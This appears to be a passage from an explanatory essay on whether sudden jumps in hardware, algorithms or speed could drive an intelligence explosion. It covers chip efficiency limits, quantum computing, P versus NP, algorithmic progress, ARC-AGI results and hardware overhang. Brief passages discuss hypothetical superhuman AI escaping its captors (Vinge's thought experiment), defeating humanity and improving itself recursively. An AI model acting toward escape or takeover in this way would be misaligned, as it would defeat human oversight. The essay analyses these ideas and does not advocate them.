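Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Electricity and cooling limit how many of these chips a data centre can run, so energy efficiency, the number of operations per joule, matters as much as the speed of each chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. The efficiency of GPUs also grew at the slower rate, 29% a year, in the fifteen years before the paper.

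The total computing used for AI has grown much faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. More efficient chips explain only a small part of this growth. Developers got most of the rest by using more chips and electricity and training for longer.

To find out how much room for improvement is left, Ho and colleagues estimate how much energy a present-day (CMOS) chip must turn into heat for each operation. Part of this energy goes into switching transistors. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor needs roughly ten to several hundred times as much energy to switch reliably, and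 even a very economical circuit must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers.

Charging the wires between the transistors probably takes even more energy:

energy per operation = C × L × N × V²

Here C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it holds per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut this energy 49-fold, and smaller transistors would need shorter wires. But capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, and under an industry roadmap the spacing of transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

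Ho and colleagues drew values at random from a plausible range for each quantity. Their middle estimate is that efficiency can improve about 207-fold over Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, though either 40-fold or 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. At the past rate of doubling, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

This also limits how cheap computing can become. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If manufacturers gave the chips away, the cost of computing would fall only 11-fold. With the 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, it would fall about 2,300-fold, and it would fall further only if electricity also became cheaper.

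Other technologies might go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, estimates that chips close to Landauer's limit would be at least a million times as efficient as today's. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do better, and Lloyd's ultimate limits are much higher. Manufacturers could also make more chips. By Forethought's estimate, AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold, and using solar panels on Earth to capture 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses, would power about 300,000 times as many chips.

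None of these gains would be sudden, because engineers have to design and test new chips and then build factories to make them. A developer could expand faster by taking over chips that other companies already own, but one with 5% of the world's AI chips could gain at most 20-fold this way.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer can work on every possible answer to a problem at once, but reading the result gives only one of them. Each answer has a number called an amplitude, and the chance of reading that answer is the square of its amplitude. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to raise the amplitude of the right answer before anyone reads the result.

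In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum algorithm for finding the one right answer among N when nothing indicates which it is. Each answer starts with an amplitude of 1/√N. Each step adds about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude at first and less towards the end, so the amplitude gets close to 1 after about 0.79√N steps. With a million possible answers, Grover's algorithm takes 785 steps, while an ordinary computer has to check 500,000 answers on average. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on a search with no clues.

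A problem that consists of n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible answers. Grover's algorithm can search them in about 2^(n/2) steps, so it can handle twice as many choices as an ordinary search in the same number of steps. But the steps are slow, because a large quantum computer has to correct errors constantly. Suppose an ordinary computer checks 10¹² answers a second and a quantum computer performs only 1,000 steps a second. With 10¹⁸ possible answers, each takes about twelve days. With 100 times as many answers, the quantum computer is ten times as fast as the ordinary one, but the search takes it almost four months. Sharing the search among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times as fast, whereas 100 ordinary computers would search 100 times as fast as one.

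Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers gives a much larger gain because it uses a pattern in the problem. To factor 15, it divides successive powers of 2 by 15 and keeps the remainders. These are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half the cycle's length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer can process all the powers together and cancel out the answers that do not fit the cycle's length.

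Most search problems have no such cycle, so Shor's method does not help with them. Quantum computers should also be very good at simulating molecules and materials, which might help engineers design better chips. But nobody has found a comparable gain for training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

The machines also have to become much larger. In December 2024 Google reported results from Willow, a chip with 105 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. Google's engineers protected one qubit of information by spreading it over many qubits, and the error rate fell by about half each time they enlarged the group. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking a common form of encryption with Shor's algorithm would take just under a million qubits and less than a week. In 2019 he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million qubits.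 Better algorithms produced much of this reduction, so a quantum jump could come partly from software. But it would speed up code-breaking and chemistry much more than AI.

### A fast algorithm for hard problems

Some problems have a huge number of possible solutions, but each is easy to check. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) gives the examples of solving a large jigsaw puzzle, scheduling an airline's flights and setting a neural network's weights so that it classifies images correctly. Trying every possibility soon becomes hopeless and, as with AIXItl, a faster computer hardly helps. The table shows how much larger a problem a computer can solve in the same time if it becomes a million times as fast.

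| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest problem after the speedup |
|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times as large |
| n² | 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | 100 times as large |
| n¹⁰ | 4 times as large |
| 2ⁿ, for exhaustive search through n binary choices | 20 choices larger |

If computers became a million times faster, a company that could just manage to compare every possible selection from 50 projects could do so for only about 70. For a problem that takes n² steps on an input of size n, the same speedup would allow inputs about 1,000 times larger.

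An algorithm is polynomial if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which is written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. A polynomial algorithm for any one of the hardest problems in NP, known as NP-complete problems, would yield polynomial algorithms for all the others.

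An exhaustive search over 100 binary choices has about 10³⁰ possibilities to try, while an algorithm that took n² steps would need 10,000 steps. A faster chip cannot provide a speedup this large.

In a letter to John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how many steps a machine needs to determine whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. If the number grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could completely replace mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. People would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

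This machine, unlike an oracle for the halting problem, would only look for proofs up to a fixed length n. Ordinary computers can already do this by trying every string of n symbols. If there are N such strings, n is proportional to the logarithm of N, so Gödel was asking whether N steps could be cut to about log N or (log N)². He thought this entirely possible, because such large reductions occur elsewhere in mathematics. A year earlier, the mathematician John Nash had guessed nearly the opposite in a letter to the US National Security Agency. He conjectured that, for almost all sufficiently complex codes, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length.

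A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would break almost all the encryption used on the internet, because a computer can easily check whether it has found the right key. P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Aaronson points out that anyone with such an algorithm could use it to search for formal proofs of the other six, provided the proofs were not too long. He suggests a limit of perhaps 10¹² symbols, depending on the algorithm's speed.

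The algorithm would also make something like Solomonoff induction practical. Suppose we ask whether some program of at most n bits can print a given set of data within t steps. Anyone can check a proposed program by running it for t steps, so this question is in NP as long as t is not too large. A computer with the algorithm could find the shortest such program by working out its bits one at a time. That program would often reveal the pattern behind the data, though it might capture the wrong pattern if there were too little data. The method would also miss short programs that took longer than t steps to run.

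Even P = NP would not automate every kind of thought. As Aaronson says, it would help only with creative work whose results a program can quickly check. To compose a symphony as good as Mozart's, a computer would need a program that recognizes one. An algorithm for NP problems might help to train a neural network on the preferences of hundreds of experts, but we cannot work out mathematically how well that network would rate symphonies. Perfect play at Go on boards of any size is probably harder than the problems in NP, so it might remain infeasible too.

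A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems could cause a larger and more sudden jump than any other source, since people can copy a program in minutes and run it on computers they already have. But such an algorithm is probably impossible, and even a proof that P = NP might change little in practice, because a polynomial algorithm can be too slow to use. One that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needs about 10³⁰¹ of them when n is only 2, while an exponential algorithm that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps needs fewer than two even when n is a million. Aaronson replies that such cases are rare. Most of the problems in P that people care about take time proportional to n, n² or n³, and researchers have often started with an algorithm that takes n⁶ or n¹⁰ steps and then found a faster one.

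A proof might also show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. Levin search would then solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time whenever a solution exists, but it would probably be far too slow to use, as it is for Solomonoff induction.

### Do hard problems prevent an intelligence explosion?

If P ≠ NP, no machine can solve every large NP-complete problem quickly, however intelligent it is. The AI researcher Drew McDermott used this against Chalmers, who had argued that people would reach greater-than-human AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. According to Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all the problems of a given size in an NP-complete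 class, with the size depending on the number of improvements made. If P ≠ NP, no method can do this.

Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P probably does not equal NP, but reply that an intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, which could happen even if P does not equal NP. Muehlhauser later reported that he had sent McDermott this reply and that McDermott agreed with it.

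McDermott also objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument already assumes that each generation improves by at least some fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether improvements would in fact stay that large. Chalmers says he has no decisive argument that they would, and that the case for a singularity may depend largely on this question.

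The writer Ramez Naam illustrates the objection with numbers. He assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can solve a design problem twice as hard. It can therefore design a mind with √2, or about 1.41, times the team's intelligence. That is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence, so progress stops.

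*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that this makes no sense, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent mind by copying itself. Naam's rule also seems to rule out the AI he starts with, since a team with an intelligence of 1 could design only a mind with an intelligence of 1. If the team got past that limit by spending more time or money, the AI could too. The remaining objection is that each improvement may take more time or money than the last, which is a question about research that complexity theory does not answer.

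Gwern doubts every step of the wider argument. It holds that intelligent agents mostly face problems that are NP-complete or harder, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving slightly larger problems then brings slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences.

The hardness results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, no known algorithm quickly finds the shortest route through every large set of cities, but people have found the shortest route for an example with 85,900 points. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also hard in this sense, yet computers play both far better than people without playing perfectly.

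Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his best with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016. Based on their ratings, Komodo would win about 94% of single games and, if we ignore draws, about 99.8% of five-game matches. Human brains face the same mathematical limits as computers, yet people have changed the world far more than other animals have. Aaronson similarly argues that to defeat humanity, machines would only need imperfect methods that are better than the ones evolution gave us.

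These replies refute the claim that P ≠ NP rules out an intelligence explosion. But Gwern's examples may make hard problems look easier than they are. Aaronson thinks our experience is biased because we do not try to solve search problems that we know are hopeless. Cryptographers create problems that have no good shortcuts, and for many NP problems, finding a reasonable approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. Computer scientists conjecture that some NP problems are hard even for quantum computers. So an intelligent machine would still be unable to do some useful things, and more speed alone would seldom change that. Like people, it would have to find better methods for particular kinds of problem.

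### Better machine-learning algorithms

Machine-learning researchers have already found many better methods. They usually measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency by the training compute it saves, so a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations is a tenfold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to data on hundreds of published models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the fit gave a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain over ten years.

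Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a small part of the gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time to see how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computation. Together, all the changes they tested, including the change of network design, made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older one, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Including estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting up text and networks that use only some of their parts at a time brought the total to about 76.

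They think the missing gains appear only when developers use much more computing power. Before 2017, many language models used LSTM networks, which read text one piece at a time. Researchers then introduced the transformer, which can process many pieces together during training and is the basis of current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If this trend continues to the training compute of 2023, about 10²² operations, even an early kind of transformer would have a 352-fold advantage.

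Another large gain came in 2022, when researchers found a better way to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale, and that the other improvements they counted gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or nearly twelve doublings, of which the two large steps account for about ten.

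The calculation extrapolates a long way, because the networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights. It also leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered whether newer algorithms gain more from extra computation and judged the effect negligible. But its data came from published models, and newer ones usually had both better algorithms and more training compute, so the two effects are hard to separate. The controlled experiments seem to be better evidence on this point, even though they covered only small networks.

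Gundlach and colleagues estimate an average gain of 2.1-fold a year, against 2.83-fold in the earlier work. Part of the difference may come from how they count the years, since a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for the link between newer algorithms and larger budgets could lower the earlier total by about a factor of ten.

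Estimates also differ because researchers count different things. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which Patel and Han argued in September 2026 was the main source of progress in the first stage of training. The total from Gundlach and colleagues also excludes reasoning models, which use more inference compute on each question. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute.

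Whether algorithms show any progress can depend on what they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only some of their parts at a time. The series improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs trained on the same budgets, because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale. But it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly gain over them is zero. A fast historical rate therefore does not mean that today's algorithms will improve as quickly.

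AI training may still have a great deal of room to become more efficient. Forethought starts from the estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. Before GPT-6 existed, the group assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, each as useful as one in the brain. If so, matching the brain's efficiency would cut the operations needed by a factor of 100,000. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 powers of ten for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, which gives a middle estimate of about a trillion-fold improvement. That would take 37 years if efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, or 27 years at 2.83-fold. The estimate is very rough, since nobody knows how useful an operation in the brain is or how close to the limit any algorithm could get.

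The transformer is the closest thing to a sudden jump in the recent record. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets, as much as three years of growth in training compute. Further gains came only as budgets rose. In small experiments, an algorithm like this may do little better than existing ones, or even worse, so researchers may need a lot of computing power to discover it as well as to use it.

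The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much this could matter for an intelligence explosion. Economists often assume that AI capability C is the product of algorithm quality A and training compute T:

C = A × T

A hundredfold better algorithm then makes capability 100 times as high immediately. The appendix contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms need more compute to be of any use:

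C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If both are 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 10,000 doesn't change C, because T is still 100. If T then rises to 1,000, C becomes 1,000,000, so ten times as much compute raises C a hundredfold. But if a developer starts with far more compute than its algorithms can use, a better algorithm raises capability at once.

The real relationship probably lies somewhere between these equations. The same appendix also suggests that the past may be a poor guide. Developers' budgets were growing, which may be why they found algorithms that work best at large scale. If they had been limited to a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for and found algorithms that made better use of those chips.

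## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

A human-level AI would finish its work sooner on much faster hardware. That isn't enough for the singularity argument, whose third premise is that extra computing makes machines more capable as well as faster.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind running fast. In his example, captors who think a million times more slowly than you have locked you in your home. You would have a year to think in every 32 seconds of their time, and Vinge had little doubt that you would eventually find a way out. He expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed would be more than 57,000 years of thought.

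Vinge finds it hard to describe strong superhumanity, which is a better kind of mind. He illustrates it by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand dog years would "add up to any human insight". Presumably it would not, so speed cannot make up for every missing ability.

A fast human may be less limited than a fast dog, because dogs cannot keep notes, follow written instructions or study what other dogs discovered centuries ago. In *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, an online discussion, one reader points out that a person can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, though very slowly, and asks whether a better kind of mind is therefore only a much faster one. A fast enough person could run the program of a far better mind with pencil and paper. But somebody would have to find that program first, and a fast human, unlike a fast dog,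 could at least search for it. Even then, the person running the program might not understand what it was doing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his 2014 book, explains that he contrasts it with a collective of smaller minds and with "quality superintelligence", which can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom thinks each kind could eventually produce the others, so all three could eventually do the same things. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) had suggested that better designs and learning algorithms may matter even more than speed and memory.

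Chalmers would not count a speed superintelligence as more intelligent than a human, since he stipulates that extra speed alone is not extra intelligence. The stipulation is partly a choice about how to use the word "intelligence". But it covers only an increase in speed "with no other relevant changes", and it is hard to make a mind faster without changing anything else that matters.

### What runs faster, and by whose clock?

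Hutter shows why by separating an agent from the environment it observes and acts on. Either can run faster without the other.

| What runs faster | Thinking per observation | Observations per unit of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment together | Same | Same |
| Only the agent | More | Fewer |
| Only the environment | Less | More |

If simulated people and their world both run faster, the change can be measured only by a clock outside the simulation. The people could not tell that everything had sped up unless they could see the real world, which would seem to slow down.

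If an agent speeds up but its environment does not, the agent can reason more about everything it sees. Suppose a robot's camera takes ten pictures a second and its processor becomes 1,000 times as fast. The robot can do 1,000 times as much reasoning about each picture, but it still gets only ten pictures a second. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, because reflection is a key part of intelligence. He adds that there may be a limit to how much any agent can do with limited information. Vinge's prisoner has this problem, with thousands of years to think but very little data from outside.

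Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter compares a faster environment to colleagues who answer more quickly. You would get more done and make better-informed decisions, but you would have less time to think about each answer, and past some point you could not use the extra information.

A faster agent therefore makes more intelligent decisions as measured by the environment's clock, which is the one that matters to slower rivals, but it becomes less well informed as measured by its own. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

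### When extra steps change the answer

In a Gresham College lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) found it hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence. He thought a superintelligence might instead have a very large memory and a reliable way of finding things in it, while raw speed "can always be ramped up with enough parallelism".

A program that adds up a company's accounts performs a fixed list of steps and stops, so a faster computer only produces the same answer sooner. But many AI programs are what Hutter calls anytime algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they have to stop, and usually a better one if they have run for longer. On a faster computer, a chess program can look further ahead in the same time and may choose a different move.

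If such a program has a deadline, making it ten times as fast has the same effect as giving it ten times as long, so speed improves the answer whenever extra time would have. A human lifetime is also a deadline, because nobody can work on a single problem for a thousand years. A series of people can, but each has to spend years learning what the earlier ones knew. A speed superintelligence might therefore solve problems that no individual human could, even if it had no ability that humans lack.

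How much speed matters depends on how quickly answers improve with extra steps. Hutter notes that some algorithms reach perfect answers to simple, well-defined problems if they have unlimited computing. On realistic problems that require learning, most of them stop improving before their answers are perfect.

### What more search buys in board games

Board games allow a clean measurement of a program's strength, based on its results against other programs. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The network suggests good moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue.

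Jones measured strength in Elo points. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. Over the middle of the range, increasing training compute tenfold added about 500 points. A program with twice as much training compute as its opponent won roughly two games in three.

He then took finished networks and varied only the number of positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512. Plotted against the logarithm of the amount of search, each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steadily, then levelling off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to part of such a curve and accurately predicted the rest.

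Training and search could also replace each other. A network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position. Where both curves are steep, this implies that doubling the search is worth about 130 Elo points, or again about two wins in three games. The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to add strength with much less computing than training. His explanation is that search only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

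A toy model gives a similar rate of improvement. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps extra computing in Hex gives a player more strategies to choose from, though Jones warns that the similarity may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later reported similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

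Fixed gains from repeated doubling add up to a large advantage in a contest. In the toy model, a player with a million times as many draws as its opponent loses only about one game in a million. Real Hex programs stop improving before that point on small boards. Jones's best ones already matched perfect play on the 9×9 board, so extra speed could not make them stronger there.

### What longer reasoning buys language models

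Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Users can often set the model's effort level, and a higher level usually means more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published a chart in which the model's score on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used to produce answers.

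The foundation ARC Prize tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and publishes their scores and costs. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. In the older tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per task.

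By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 97.5% at both levels. On 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model solved eight at maximum effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed three that it had solved at high effort. If effort made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The model failed three other tasks at both levels. People with no training can do these tasks, since at least two members of the public had solved each task in the set.

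Extra reasoning also added little at the top of the range on longer office-type work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks in 55 fields. OpenAI's figures imply a score of 51.9 at medium effort, 1.7 points lower.

Developers can also spend inference compute on a larger model instead of longer reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) lists scores of 51, 55 and 59 on a broad index for the three sizes of GPT-5.6, all at maximum effort. The middle model costs about 2.5 times as much per task as the smallest, and the largest costs twice as much as the middle one. The scores therefore rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of cost, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

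The results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. In this test the system plays unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize tested the model in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it kept its earlier reasoning, and software condensed long conversations so that it could keep using them.

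| Effort | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by 46%, probably because a model that reasons better before each move wastes fewer moves, and every move costs money. More effort per step therefore did not mean more computing in total. The gains shrank from 16 points for the first increase above medium to 3 for the last.

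Keeping the earlier reasoning made a much larger difference than any increase in effort. With it, the model scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, so further reasoning could add very little. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about three times as high with a sixth as many output tokens. These results support Wilks's emphasis on memory. Some of the low scores came from making a model work out the same things repeatedly, and a faster processor would only have sped up the repetition.

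OpenAI's settings might have given its model an unfair advantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every user and were not developed for the test. ARC Prize still uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies.

Earlier models failed in ways that more time would probably not have fixed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often saw what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, or mistook the game for one they already knew. Sometimes they completed a level without learning how the game worked. Once a model has settled on a false rule, more reasoning can take it further from the answer.

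Spending heavily did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and the full test at maximum effort cost almost $20,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high with notes only, for about $26,000. Most of that improvement must have come from a better model, since the test cost only about a third more.

ARC-AGI-3 also favours a fast thinker. The games wait for each move, as in Hutter's case where only the agent speeds up. They follow fixed rules, so a few observations can support a great deal of reasoning. At maximum effort with its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize warns that the real world is more complex and open-ended than these games.

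### One long attempt or many short ones

A developer with spare computing can let a model reason for longer, or it can run many separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. Repeated attempts are only useful if somebody can tell which one succeeded. A program can check a formal proof line by line or run software against tests, so many attempts at such problems can be worth paying for.

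When there is no way to check the answers, the usual substitute is to make many attempts and choose the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and scatters the rest among many different wrong answers. The right answer will almost always win a vote among a thousand attempts. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, that answer will almost always win. The extra computing has then made the result worse, because a single attempt had a 30% chance of being right.

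Separate attempts also cannot build on each other. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. If the model can check each step and retry it before moving on, it needs only about 20 single-step tries on average. Longer reasoning can therefore achieve much more than parallel attempts with the same number of operations, provided the model detects its mistakes as it goes.

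One fast mind is usually better than many slow ones. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group can have more varied knowledge and methods, but a single fast mind could try different methods one after another.

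Repeated attempts can also produce the steady rise and levelling off seen in the measurements. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a program can recognise every correct answer. The model solves 25 of the tasks once in 10 attempts on average, 25 once in 100, 25 once in 1,000, and the last 25 never. Ten attempts at each task would solve about 19 of them, a hundred would solve 43, a thousand 66 and ten thousand 75. Up to a thousand attempts, each tenfold increase in computing adds 23 or 24 tasks, so the curve looks as if it could go on rising. A faster computer would reach 75 sooner, but solving the last 25 tasks would take a better model or new information.

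## What would a sudden jump do that steady growth does not?

When computing power grows steadily, developers can train a somewhat larger model, find out what it can do and adjust their methods before the next increase. After a sudden jump, the hardware would have far more power than existing programs were designed to use.

### Hardware overhang

Vinge expected software to lag behind hardware, and he thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

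If he was right about the lag, there will already be more hardware than the first human-level program needs. A hardware overhang is existing computing power that no available program can yet turn into intelligence. Salamon (2011) points out that once the program exists, its owners could run it at far more than human speed and copy it.

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examines a forecast it traces to Vinge, Solomonoff and Moravec. They expected computers as powerful as the brain to become cheap and the software to follow within about two decades, so that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg doubts that the software would follow so reliably. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without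 an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Progress may depend on rare ideas that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

The talk's main conclusion is that a singularity would be gradual if it came early and abrupt if it came late. If the software is easy to write, human-level AI will arrive early, on machines close to the largest its developers can afford. The developers will have little computing power left for extra copies, so any intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If the software is hard to write, hardware will keep improving in the meantime, and the developers will be able to run many copies, or very fast ones, at once. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent argument for a singularity that was both late and gradual.

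A jump in hardware before the software is ready would have the same effect as a long delay in writing the software. At the recent rate of improvement in chip efficiency, a thousandfold jump would create as much overhang as 27 years of waiting.

### Building a model takes more computing than running it

Sandberg's case for a gradual start assumes that developers with barely enough computing power to build an AI also have barely enough to run it. This is false for current language models. Hippke (2020) observes in *Measuring hardware overhang* that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it.

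In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per token, because the program also has to work out how to adjust every weight. The operations used to train a model on 10¹³ tokens could therefore generate

(6/2) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10¹³ tokens

whatever the size of the model. Suppose a person's thinking is worth 10 tokens a second, which is no more than an assumption. Then 3 × 10¹³ tokens would take one person about 95,000 years without a break. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could afterwards run about 350,000 copies at that speed, day and night.

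The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, and long documents need extra operations. The assumption about people matters more. If an AI needed 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, perhaps because it had to reason at length or make many attempts, the same chips would supply only 95 person-years. A thousandfold jump in speed would then bring the total back to 95,000.

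Even an early AI could therefore arrive with a large overhang. Shulman and Sandberg's rule needs correcting, because how abrupt the change is depends both on when the AI arrives and on how much more computing it takes to build than to run.

### A trillion-fold jump

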